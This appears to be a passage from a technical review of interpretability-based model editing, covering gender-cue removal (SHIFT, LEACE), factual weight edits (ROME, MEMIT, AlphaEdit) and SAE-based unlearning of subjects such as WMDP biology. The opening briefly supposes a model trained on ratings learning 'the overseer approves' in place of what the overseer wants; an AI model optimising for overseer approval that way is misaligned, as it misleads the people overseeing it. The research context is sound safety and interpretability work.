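They have a harder case in mind than gender. If people train a model by rating its answers, it could learn the concept "the overseer approves" or the concept "this is what the overseer wants". Both may fit the ratings equally well, and there may be no data that separates them. A judge who could read the model's features might still be able to tell which one the model had learned.

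The judge has to understand both the features and the task well enough to decide which features are relevant. A feature for hospitals is easy to classify, but one that is active on descriptions of women doing caring work would not be. The researchers acknowledge that labels may differ between annotators. They also knew that gender was the unwanted cue, so the experiment doesn't show that a judge would notice a cue nobody expected.

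The gender cue was also unusually easy to remove. The Alignment Forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports that ablating only the ten features in the embedding SAE brings Pythia's accuracy to 85.6% and its worst-group accuracy to 72.3%, almost as good as ablating all 55. The embedding represents single tokens before any layer has processed them, so these features can only capture individual words like "she". Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biased training set and training on an early layer gave 93.7% accuracy and 89.2% on the worst group, without any SAE. On the layer that Marks and colleagues used, deletion reached only 86.5%, less than SHIFT with retraining, but someone building a classifier can choose the better layer.

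The post concludes that the dataset is too simple, not that SHIFT is a bad method, and this seems right. A better test would use a cue that no list of words can capture, such as flattery in a model that scores answers, but its authors knew of no such test.

### Erasing gender with labels: INLP and LEACE

An older approach removes gender without interpreting the model. It uses activations labelled by gender to compute a transformation after which gender is no longer linearly readable. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) does this with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier to predict gender and ablates the direction of its weights. It repeats this with a new classifier on the result until no linear classifier beats guessing. This can take dozens of rounds, and each round removes a dimension that other concepts may share. *Better Hit the Nail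 on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection based on the difference between the group means hides gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changes the rest of the space less.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) finds the smallest change that works. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that the following conditions are equivalent, where z is the gender label:

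E[x′ | woman] = E[x′ | man]

Cov(x′, z) = 0

no predictor of the form w·x′ + b has a lower expected loss than the best constant, for any convex loss

The first condition implies the third because a linear predictor's average score is the same for both groups when their means are equal, and a convex loss is never lower on average than at the average score. It is therefore enough to equalise the means. Let δ be the difference between the two means, μ the overall mean and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. For a concept with two values and an invertible Σ, their formula reduces to

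x′ = x − s(x)·δ,  s(x) = δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

The average of s is exactly 1 higher in one group than in the other, so subtracting s(x)·δ from each activation makes the two groups' mean activations equal. The vector δ is the same difference in means that people use for steering. LEACE measures gender along Σ⁻¹δ, the direction that best detects it, but removes it along δ, the direction in which gender moves the activation.

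To erase part of speech, which had 18 categories, LEACE removed 17 dimensions from the activations of BERT, an older language model. INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left some of the information linearly readable.

LEACE needs a gender label for every example used to fit it, but none afterwards. Those labels would be useless in SHIFT's training set, where all the professors are male and all the nurses are female. LEACE would make the mean representations of the two groups equal, and a linear layer retrained on the result could do no better than a constant guess. To use LEACE, someone would first have to find biographies or other texts in which gender varies separately from these jobs.

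### What a guarantee against linear readout leaves out

Information about gender can remain even when men and women have equal means. Suppose after erasure every woman has the value 0 along some direction, while three quarters of the men have +1 and one quarter have −3. Both means are 0, so logistic regression learns nothing from this direction. But the rule "above 0.5 means a man" is right for all the women and 75% of the men, and a later layer of a neural network can easily compute this rule. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the related point that a linear score can still rank members of one group above the other when the means are equal.

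Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can stop every nonlinear classifier from recovering a concept without damaging the activations, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

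The guarantee also applies only to the dataset as a whole. Gender may be unreadable across all professions but still readable among nurses, if an opposite difference in other professions offsets the difference between male and female nurses. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore suggest training each round's classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen profession.

This may explain one of the LEACE results. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of the full set of biographies and measured how much more often a classifier recognises a profession for one gender than for the other. This gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy on profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they refitted the classifier on the erased representations, the gap rose back to 0.158. Refitting after SHIFT did not restore the bias in this way, but the two experiments differ too much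 to compare directly.

Linear erasure can still have a large effect on a model. When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech at every layer of LLaMA 30B, the model's prediction loss rose from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte. Erasing a random subspace of the same size left the loss at 0.62.

### SAEBench: SHIFT as a test of SAEs

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, automated SHIFT to compare more than 200 SAEs. Their test, spurious correlation removal (SCR), replaces the judge with a probe trained to predict the unwanted cue, and ablates the features that contribute most to that probe. The biased classifier is not retrained. Its score is

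SCR = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_oracle − A_biased)

where each A is an accuracy on the intended task and the oracle is a classifier trained directly on that task. By this formula, SHIFT's own result without retraining would score 0.86 on Pythia and 0.30 on Gemma. SCR uses four pairs of professions with gender as the cue, and four pairs of product categories with the sentiment of the review as the cue. Since the probe needs labels for the cue, SCR tests how well an SAE separates concepts and gives up SHIFT's main advantage.

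A companion test, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), works without a misleading cue. It ablates the features for one class, such as dentists. The score is the accuracy lost on that class minus the average accuracy lost on the other classes.

Karvonen and colleagues mainly report SCR with 20 ablated features. On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs did best at the usual levels of sparsity, and the original SAE design did worst. Matryoshka SAEs are trained with several nested dictionaries, which encourages them to keep general features alongside specific ones. They reconstruct activations slightly less well than some of the others, so choosing an SAE by its reconstruction error would have missed the best one for this edit.

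Most designs got worse at SCR as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. The researchers attribute this to splitting: a larger dictionary divides gender among more features, so ablating 20 of them leaves the rest. The pattern mostly persisted when they ablated more features. Someone using SHIFT with a large dictionary would also have more gender features to find.

These rankings may not hold for other models. The Matryoshka advantage on SCR disappeared in the smaller Pythia-160M, perhaps because that model represents professions and gender less clearly. On TPP, SAEs trained on a randomly initialised Pythia-1B even scored higher than SAEs trained on the real model. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the weaker probes in the random model and warn against comparing scores across models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) say in *SynthSAEBench* that current benchmarks based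 on language models are too noisy to distinguish improvements in SAE design. That is hard to reconcile with the 30–40% margins SAEBench reports for SCR on Gemma, but it is a good reason to distrust small differences.

### Later versions of the edit

*Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) removes a feature by projecting the activations away from the feature's encoder direction, which detects the concept, instead of setting the feature to zero. On two sets of face images, this improved a fairness measure by a factor of 3.2 over the usual way of using SAEs. The plain projection affected performance on other tasks, and avoiding that required blending encoder directions.

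The same idea also works as a weight edit. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) splits weight matrices in the image-and-text model CLIP into 4,096 components and describes each one in words. GPT-5-mini then rates from 1 to 5 how much each component concerns the background of a picture, and the method deletes those rated 3 or higher. The aim is to stop CLIP from recognising a water bird by the water behind it. Judging the components with a model takes little effort, but the edit then depends on that model's ratings of automatically generated descriptions.

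Making a classifier ignore gender is a narrow goal, and a language model usually still needs the information that "she" refers to a woman. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025) tested whether a stereotype can be removed from Gemma 2 9B without removing that kind of information. Ablating features chosen by their causal contribution reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions without making the model worse at recognising demographic groups from names. For stereotypes about education, ablating features chosen by correlation worked better, so the causal estimates that SHIFT relies on are not always the best way to choose which features to remove.

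## Changing one fact by editing weights, and by editing features

Removing gender from a classifier affects every biography it processes, but changing a single fact should affect much less. Someone who edits a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome presumably wants the Louvre to stay in Paris. The best-known weight edits are designed to make this kind of change, and most build on ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*.

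### Where the model recalls a fact

ROME treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object: the Eiffel Tower, is located in, Paris. To find the activations that matter for recalling it, Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". The first run is normal. In the second, strong random noise on the embeddings of the subject's tokens hides which building the prompt is about, so "Paris" becomes less likely. The third run has the same noise, but the experimenter restores one activation to its value from the first run. The indirect effect of that activation is

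IE = p(Paris, noise, one activation restored) − p(Paris, noise)

In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 true statements. Restoring the layer 15 residual stream at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers take in the subject's name and add stored information about it, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt.

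### The feed-forward layer as a memory

An MLP's output is W·k, where k is the list of its neurons' activations and the columns of W are the neurons' output vectors. ROME treats W as a memory that returns a stored value v for each key k. The key stands for a subject, and the value holds information about it. If the keys all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, the matrix

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ

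returns exactly vⱼ when the input is kⱼ, because all the other terms are multiplied by a dot product of zero. Real keys overlap, so the memory is only approximate and a new entry can disturb old ones.

*MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) supports this picture with a formula for building an MLP that stores a chosen set of facts without training. The MLP needs on the order of F log F parameters to store F facts, which is the best possible rate, and its facts can be edited without retraining. This proves that an MLP can work as this kind of memory, though a pretrained model may store its facts in a less orderly way.

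### The rank-one update

The edit needs a key for the Eiffel Tower and a value that leads the model to predict Rome. To compute the key k\*, ROME puts each of about 50 short random texts in front of the subject's name and averages the neurons' activations at the name's last token.

ROME finds the value v\* by gradient descent while keeping the model's weights fixed. It optimises a vector that replaces the MLP's output at the last token of "Eiffel Tower", so that the model is likely to answer "Rome". A second term in the objective penalises any change in how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still treats the Eiffel Tower as a tower.

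The last step writes the pair into the weights:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ,  Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

Here W is the old output matrix, Ŵ the new one, and C the sum of kkᵀ over keys collected from Wikipedia text. The vector Λ is the correction from the old value to the new one, suitably scaled. For the input k\*, the new matrix returns exactly v\*. For any other key k, it adds the fraction

(k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

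of the same correction. Of all the changes that return v\* for k\*, this one disturbs the values of the Wikipedia keys least, measured by squared error.

The matrix C does much to limit the edit's effect on other subjects. Imagine a layer with only two neurons, one active on landmarks in general and the other mostly on the Eiffel Tower. The tower's key is (1, 1) and the Louvre's is (1, 0). Suppose C is diagonal with entries 9 and 1, because the first neuron is much more active on ordinary text. Then C⁻¹k\* is (1/9, 1), and the Louvre receives (1/9) / (10/9), or 10%, of the push towards Rome, compared with half without C.

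Although the update has rank one, it changes nearly every neuron in the layer. The output vector of neuron i goes from dᵢ to dᵢ + (C⁻¹k\*)ᵢ·Λ, so these vectors shift along the same direction by different amounts. The result resembles a steering vector that is applied when the tower's name appears.

### Many facts at once: MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME edits one fact at a time. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, edits thousands together. Let the columns of K₁ be the keys of the new facts, and the columns of R the corrections they need. The update to a layer is

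Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where C₀ is the average of kkᵀ on ordinary text multiplied by a constant, which sets how much weight the old facts get. MEMIT minimises the total error over old and new facts, so it doesn't force the layer to return the new values exactly. In the two-neuron example, with C₀ equal to the earlier C, a single edit would move the tower's output only 10/19, or 53%, of the way to v\*.

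MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers. For GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose layers 3 to 8. The algorithm first finds a residual-stream vector at layer 8 that produces the new answer. It then edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of the required change, recomputes the activations, edits layer 4 to supply a fifth of what remains, and so on up to layer 8.

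Both methods protect old facts only by making errors on them costly. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, instead confine the update to directions that the old facts don't use. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the columns of K₀ and compute the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. An eigenvector with eigenvalue zero is perpendicular to every one of these keys. If the columns of Û are those eigenvectors, the projection P = ÛÛᵀ gives

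(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

for any Δ, so the layer's output for the 100,000 facts stays the same. The final update also includes K_p, the keys of facts from earlier edits, in order to preserve them:

Δ_AlphaEdit = R K₁ᵀP (K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. In practice eigenvalues are hardly ever exactly zero, so AlphaEdit counts everything up to 0.01 as zero, which makes the guarantee approximate. It also needs unused directions. The two-neuron layer has none, since both entries of C are positive, and AlphaEdit could not edit it at all. If the second entry were zero, the update would depend only on the second neuron and leave the Louvre exactly where it was.

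### The scores as first published

The next table gives the original results, from 2022 to 2024, on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements that the ROME team wrote for testing edits. Later work has made these results look much less impressive. Efficacy is the percentage of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the true one. Generality is the same percentage measured on reworded prompts. Specificity is the percentage of prompts about similar subjects, such as other buildings in Paris, for which the true answer still has the higher probability.

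| Model and number of facts | Method | Efficacy | Generality | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, one | Unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| | Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| | Knowledge Neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, 10,000 | Unedited | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| | ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| | MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, 2,000 in batches | Unedited | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
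| | MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| | AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

When editing a single fact, ROME was the only method that did well on all three measures. Knowledge Neurons, an older method that estimates which neurons contribute to a fact and rewrites their output vectors, hardly changed anything. ROME's scores started to fall at 32 facts, and at 10,000 they were about 50% on every measure, what a model would get by guessing between the two answers.

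AlphaEdit's specificity fell by almost 22 points, which is harder to reconcile with its guarantee. The guarantee covers the sampled Wikipedia facts, and many of CounterFact's neighbouring subjects may have keys that differ from the keys of all those facts. AlphaEdit's advantage over MEMIT also depends on the model. On GPT-J, Fang and colleagues found that MEMIT still had an efficacy of 98.6% after 2,000 edits.

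### Writing the answer out

Comparing two probabilities is a lenient test, because a model can assign a higher probability to "Rome" than to "Paris" and still write something else. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared a stricter but common evaluation with a realistic one, making each edit separately on a fresh copy of Llama 2 7B Chat. In the common evaluation, the tester supplies the correct answer token by token and checks whether the model predicts each next token. In the realistic one, the model writes the whole answer itself. The table gives efficacy in percent under the common evaluation, then under the realistic one. ZsRE and QAEdit are question-answering datasets.

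| Method | ZsRE | CounterFact | QAEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96.4, then 74.1 | 99.6, then 83.6 | 95.5, then 58.5 |
| MEMIT | 95.0, then 68.5 | 99.7, then 79.7 | 92.9, then 55.2 |
| MEND | 96.7, then 28.8 | 99.7, then 47.8 | 94.2, then 33.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0, then 56.2 | 100.0, then 86.7 | 100.0, then 61.1 |

MEND uses a second network, trained in advance, to predict the weight change. Supplying the correct earlier tokens during evaluation hides mistakes, because the model never has to continue from its own wrong first word. If a model gets each of four tokens right 80% of the time when the earlier ones are correct, it writes the full answer correctly 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the time. "Rome" is one of the easiest targets for an edit.

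Generality was worse. On QAEdit, ROME's edits held for 41% of rewordings in the realistic evaluation. On CounterFact, they held for only 45% even in the common evaluation, compared with the 96% that ROME's original paper reported for GPT-2 XL. The models differ, but I expect most of the gap comes from the stricter criterion, which requires the model to produce the new answer.

### Consequences that do not follow

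Editing a model with ROME to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome doesn't also give it the fact that Rome has a famous iron tower. The key for the edit comes from the tower's name, and a question such as "What is the most famous landmark in Rome?" never produces that key. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that an edit works in only one direction, so reversing the statement takes another edit. MEMIT has the same limitation.

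Rewordings don't test for this, because they still name the subject. In 2023, Cohen, Biran and colleagues released RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests whether an edit also changes the related facts it should. They found that the editing methods of the time often failed to change these facts, and that stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

An edited model sometimes invents details that fit the new fact but aren't implied by it. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL described him as the inventor of the first vaccine. The edit left the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan, unchanged.

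### Editing works away from where tracing points

On average, ROME's edits to GPT-2 XL generalised best around layer 18, close to the layers that causal tracing had identified. But *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that, for individual facts, tracing gives no useful guidance on which layer to edit. An edit can succeed even in a layer where tracing shows little importance for that fact. ROME's success therefore may not show that tracing found where facts are stored.

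A successful edit doesn't show that the old fact was stored in the edited weights. ROME may simply add a signal for Rome that is strong enough to override the other layers' contributions. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact, which would make the choice of layer matter less.

### Decay under many edits

Facts change continually, so a useful method has to cope with one edit after another. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tracked ROME and MEMIT over long sequences of edits. At first, the model gradually lost some of the earlier edits, and facts about neighbouring subjects changed. Then the model collapsed, which coincided with sudden jumps in how far the edited layers had moved from their original weights. ROME lost almost three times as many of its earlier edits as MEMIT, though more of MEMIT's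 edits failed when they were first made.

AlphaEdit was meant to prevent this. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, June 2026) confirmed AlphaEdit's published efficacy, generality and specificity after 2,000 edits on all three original models, then extended the test to 10,000 edits. The table gives efficacy on CounterFact in percent.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
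|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

Suresh and Hariharan attribute the drop to the method running out of unused directions. The GPT-J row makes that doubtful. After 10,000 edits, only about 217 had failed, so at least 4,783 of the first 5,000 must have been working. But when measured after 5,000 edits, only about 2,414 were working. Later edits would have had to restore more than 2,000 earlier ones. A fault in the 5,000-edit measurement seems more likely, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real.

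The evidence of damage to Llama 3 8B is stronger, because the damage also appears in tests of general ability run every 1,000 edits. Its score on MMLU fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1 by the end, and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts, from above 0.8 to below 0.1. Its ability to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones declined sharply after about 5,000 edits.

AlphaEdit also failed on some newer models. Its efficacy was 99.8% on Qwen2.5 3B but only 45% on Gemma 2 2B. Gemma rescales each MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, and Suresh and Hariharan think this breaks the calculation of the new value. They also report a failure on Phi-3, but the unedited model already preferred the false answer in 46% of cases, which suggests a problem with the test.

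Perhaps most worryingly, the edited models wrote incoherent text even when their efficacy was close to 100%. Suresh and Hariharan found a bug in the original text-generation code, but fixing it helped only the unedited models. They could not determine whether the editing or the remaining code caused the incoherence.

### Changing an attribute through its representation

A fact links two concepts, so it is awkward to change by editing either of them. Suppose an editor wants the model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Weakening a feature for Paris and strengthening one for Rome on every token would also change where the model places the Louvre. ROME's update avoids this because C⁻¹k\* restricts it to the Eiffel Tower and Λ supplies the new location. An editor who works with concept representations can restrict the change to the tokens of the tower's name, but then needs a representation of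 the tower's location that is separate from everything else about it.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, tested whether such separate representations can be found in Llama 2 7B. Their largest set has 3,552 cities with six attributes, including country, language and continent. To change the country of Paris, they run the model on a sentence about Tokyo, read off the part of the activation that supposedly represents the country, and copy it into a run on a prompt about Paris. They then measure

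Cause = share of questions about the country that now get Tokyo's answer

Iso = share of questions about other attributes that still get Paris's answer, averaged over those attributes

and average the two. The model should now place Paris in Japan and still place it in Europe. Copying nothing gives a Cause of 0 and an Iso of 1. Copying the entire activation gives roughly the reverse. Both therefore score about 0.5, and a method has to beat that to be of any use.

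Huang and colleagues trained an SAE with 16,384 features and used a linear classifier to pick the features that predict the attribute. For neurons, they learned a mask that selects which coordinates of the activation to copy. A third method, distributed alignment search, learns a rotation of the activation space and then copies a few of the new coordinates, so it can use directions that combine several of the original coordinates. Its multi-task version, trained both to change the target attribute and to preserve the others, scored highest of all the methods.

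That is not surprising, since its training objective matches the two things RAVEL measures, whereas an SAE learns its features without labels. The SAE was also at a disadvantage because the classifier chose features that detect the attribute, which AxBench suggests is a poor way to choose features for steering, and because the edit lost the SAE's reconstruction error. As in the SHIFT experiment, the "neurons" were not the hidden units of an MLP.

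RAVEL also measures something different from the quality of a fact edit. A city in Japan is in Asia, so an edit that changes the country should normally change the continent too. Anthropic's swap of France for China changed the capital, language and continent together, which RAVEL would penalise but which is closer to what an editor wants. For the Eiffel Tower, editing the ideal representation would change the city and country together and leave the builder and the height unchanged.

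### Several paths to one fact

Even a clean representation may not be enough if the model has other ways to reach the old answer. Shone and Dunlap found that models recall facts along several paths, so making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. The neurons on these paths generally represent concepts related to the fact. For the Eiffel Tower, one path might go through neurons for Paris and another through neurons for France. Blocking one would leave the other intact, which may be why Knowledge Neurons had so little effect.

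This partly helps a concept edit, because the editor can see which paths remain. But a neuron for Paris presumably helps with facts about the Louvre and Notre-Dame too, so switching off each additional neuron puts more facts at risk. Applying the change only when the subject's name appears would reduce that risk, though it would also miss questions that don't mention the tower.

A weight edit can work by outweighing the paths that produce the old fact, without blocking any of them. Shone and Dunlap also found, by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. If so, a vector that means "Rome" should work from many layers, which would explain why causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit. The old fact could also survive the edit and return when a question reaches it by another path. High efficacy on the edited sentence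 can't rule this out, so an editor who wants to remove "Paris" rather than outweigh it has to test questions that involve the tower in other ways.

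## Removing a whole subject from a model's knowledge

To make a model forget Harry Potter by editing individual facts, someone would have to list everything it knows about the books, the films and their author, and change each item. Researchers who want to remove a whole subject, a task usually called unlearning, tend to look for something its facts have in common and target that instead. Developers want unlearning mainly for hazardous knowledge, private data and copyrighted text, but a harmless subject raises the same difficulties. After a good edit, the model should no longer know which school Harry attends, but it should still know who wrote *The Lord of the Rings* and who Prince Harry is. A little further training should not bring the lost answers back.

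Testers ask about the subject in two formats. Multiple-choice questions test whether the model can recognise the right answer, and with four options a model with no knowledge of the subject scores about 25%. Open-ended questions test whether it can produce the answer. Many edited models lose the ability to produce answers but keep much of their ability to recognise them.

To check whether the loss lasts, researchers often use a relearning test that Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger introduced in 2024. The tester fine-tunes the edited model on texts about the subject that do not contain the answers to the test questions, then asks the questions again. If a model can name the Potions teacher after training on passages about Quidditch, it did not learn the name from those passages, so the fact probably survived the edit in some form.

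### Clamping features while the model runs

Most of the experiments compare themselves with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), a fine-tuning method from 2024. RMU trains a few layers of the model to minimise

‖h(x_forget) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x_retain) − h₀(x_retain)‖²

averaged over the tokens of two sets of texts. Here h is the activation at a chosen layer, h₀ the activation in the original model, u a fixed random direction, and c and α are constants. The first term pushes every text about the subject towards the same meaningless vector, and the second keeps the activations on other texts as they were.

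Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to remove a subject from two small Gemma models by clamping SAE features. They tested on the biology part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy measure of hazardous knowledge. To exclude lucky guesses, they counted only questions that the original model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. For the older model, that left 172 of the 1,273 questions.

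The first test used one multiple-choice question and a single feature, active mostly on text about evolution and natural selection. Setting the feature to zero had no noticeable effect, and the model still gave the right answer with a probability above 0.99. Setting it to −5 changed little. Between −10 and −20, the probability shifted to one of the wrong options, which the model eventually chose with a probability above 0.99. Stronger clamping only raised the loss on ordinary web text, though that loss stayed very low.

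The clamping formula helps explain this. The feature's activation never exceeded 10.9 on the test questions, so zeroing it subtracts at most 10.9 units of its direction. Apparently, the model had the information elsewhere or later layers compensated. Clamping to −20 subtracts up to 30.9 units and gives the feature a value that no text produces. This is closer to steering the model away from the subject than to deleting anything. If the model had simply lost the information, we would expect it to become uncertain, but it did not.

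To remove a larger part of the subject, Farrell and colleagues chose features that were often active on texts about it but rarely on general text, and clamped 10 to 50 of them at once. In the newer Gemma model, clamping could lower the WMDP score about as far as RMU did. It harmed answers on unrelated exam subjects, such as history and geography, more than RMU did, but harmed the model's predictions on web text less. They concluded that the side effects were similar to RMU's or larger, and that either the SAEs or the way of intervening would have to change a great deal.

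In a control experiment, they still used the chosen features to determine when to intervene, but pushed along the directions of randomly chosen features. In the newer model, this worked much less well than pushing along the chosen features' own directions. In the older model, it worked just as well, so the chosen features there served only to detect the subject, and almost any large disturbance would then have spoiled the answer. RMU's low scores may not reflect lost knowledge alone either, since the older model answered "A" on 62% of the questions after RMU, compared with 25% before.

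### Clamping only when the subject comes up

Farrell and colleagues clamped a feature wherever its activation was above zero. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, made the condition stricter to avoid affecting other subjects. "Clamp Prime" raises the threshold slightly. "Refusal Clamp" sets a separate feature, labelled as refusal, to −500 if any of ten features typical of the subject exceeds 0.05. The table gives accuracy in percent on Gemma 2 2B.

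| Method | WMDP biology | Other subjects | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 58.6 | 57.1 | 0 |
| RMU | 31.5 | 58.3 | 0.81 |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9 | 55.2 | 0.80 |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2 | 53.5 | 0.82 |

The combined score starts from retention, the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that survives:

R = (accuracy after − 25%) / (accuracy before − 25%)

capped at 1. The score is R on the other subjects multiplied by 1 − R on the target subject. Refusal Clamp wins by less than 0.02, because it forgets slightly more. It also loses about 12% of the above-chance accuracy on other subjects, whereas RMU loses none. Khoriaty and colleagues list fewer side effects than RMU among their contributions, but these figures show the opposite.

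It is also unclear why Refusal Clamp works. It sets a refusal feature to a negative value, which should make refusals less likely, so the model is probably not declining to answer. When the researchers attacked the edited model with an optimised string of tokens, it produced gibberish, and so did the RMU model. Most likely, the ten features detect the subject and the clamping then disrupts the model's output, as in Farrell and colleagues' older model.

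If so, the edit depends on how accurately the ten features detect the subject. The model will answer a question about Hogwarts as usual if it activates none of them, and will produce gibberish in response to a question about boarding schools if it activates one. The reason given for the new threshold is also puzzling. Khoriaty and colleagues report that at most 19% of features were ever exactly zero, although an SAE is supposed to set nearly all of its features to zero on every token. They may have read the values before the SAE set them to zero.

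When a model's weights are public, anyone can also run it without the clamping. Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that the knowledge is still in the weights.

### Taking the subject out of the neurons' output vectors

*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) introduced PISCES, a method that uses SAE features to edit the model's weights. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of its neurons' output vectors, so an SAE trained on MLP outputs can also break down each of those vectors.

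For Harry Potter, PISCES keeps the features whose directions mainly promote or suppress words from the books. A person then checks the list. Let m be the SAE's reading of feature f in a neuron's output vector, and M the highest such reading among all neurons. If

m ≥ τM

PISCES replaces m with −μM, rebuilds the output vector from all of its readings, and writes the new vector back into the model. The constant τ sets how many neurons to edit, and μ sets how strongly to edit them.

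Suppose M is 2, τ is 0.5 and μ is 1. For each unit of its activation, a neuron with a reading of 1.5 adds 1.5 units of the Harry Potter direction before the edit and subtracts 2 units after it. This is the same negative clamp, but built into the weights, and its strength scales with the neuron's activation. Rebuilding a vector also adds reconstruction error, so PISCES edits only the neurons above the threshold.

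Gur-Arieh and colleagues removed eleven subjects, one at a time, from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and asked 50 open-ended questions about each. They compared PISCES with RMU, the fact-editing methods MEMIT and AlphaEdit, and ELM, which trains the model to treat the subject like a harmless alternative. Scores in the table are scaled so that the unedited model's accuracy on the same questions is 100, and each cell gives Gemma first, then Llama.

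| Method | The subject | Similar subjects | MMLU | The subject after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 16.1, 24.5 | 38.0, 58.7 | 56.9, 92.8 | 52.1, 100.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 24.5, 73.6 | 40.1, 77.2 | 57.0, 80.7 | 79.5, 102.3 |
| ELM | 15.0, 21.2 | 53.9, 71.1 | 89.3, 98.2 | 85.4, 103.1 |
| RMU | 21.8, 8.3 | 77.2, 86.7 | 92.3, 99.3 | 79.4, 93.2 |
| PISCES | 14.3, 7.7 | 84.1, 87.6 | 97.2, 99.4 | 51.5, 65.4 |

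On Llama, PISCES and RMU perform almost equally until the relearning test, where the model edited with RMU regains almost all of its original accuracy on the subject and the one edited with PISCES regains about two thirds. This is the strongest result in the study, although two thirds is still a lot for a subject that the edit was meant to remove. On Gemma, MEMIT limits relearning as well as PISCES does, but it also removes almost half of the model's MMLU accuracy, and that damage may simply make the model hard to teach.

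PISCES did best on golf, baseball and the Republic of Ireland, for which the SAE had clear features, and worse on uranium, for which it did not. Over the eleven subjects, those with better-matched features tended to keep less accuracy after the edit (a correlation of −0.72). Removing subjects that needed many features tended to lower MMLU accuracy more (a correlation of −0.64), probably because the reconstruction errors add up. Both correlations come from one model and very few subjects, but they fit the expectation that a feature for sport in general would work poorly for removing baseball.

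### Training the model to suppress features

CRISP, by Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), leaves the choice of weights to fine-tuning and uses features only to define the goal. It first picks the features that are active on many more tokens of the subject's texts than of neighbouring texts. From these it keeps the ones whose total activation on the subject's texts is also several times higher, or whatever ratio the editor sets. It then trains a LoRA addition to minimise

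α·(average activation of the chosen features on the subject's texts) + β·‖h − h₀‖² on neighbouring texts + γ·‖h − h₀‖² on a few sample sentences

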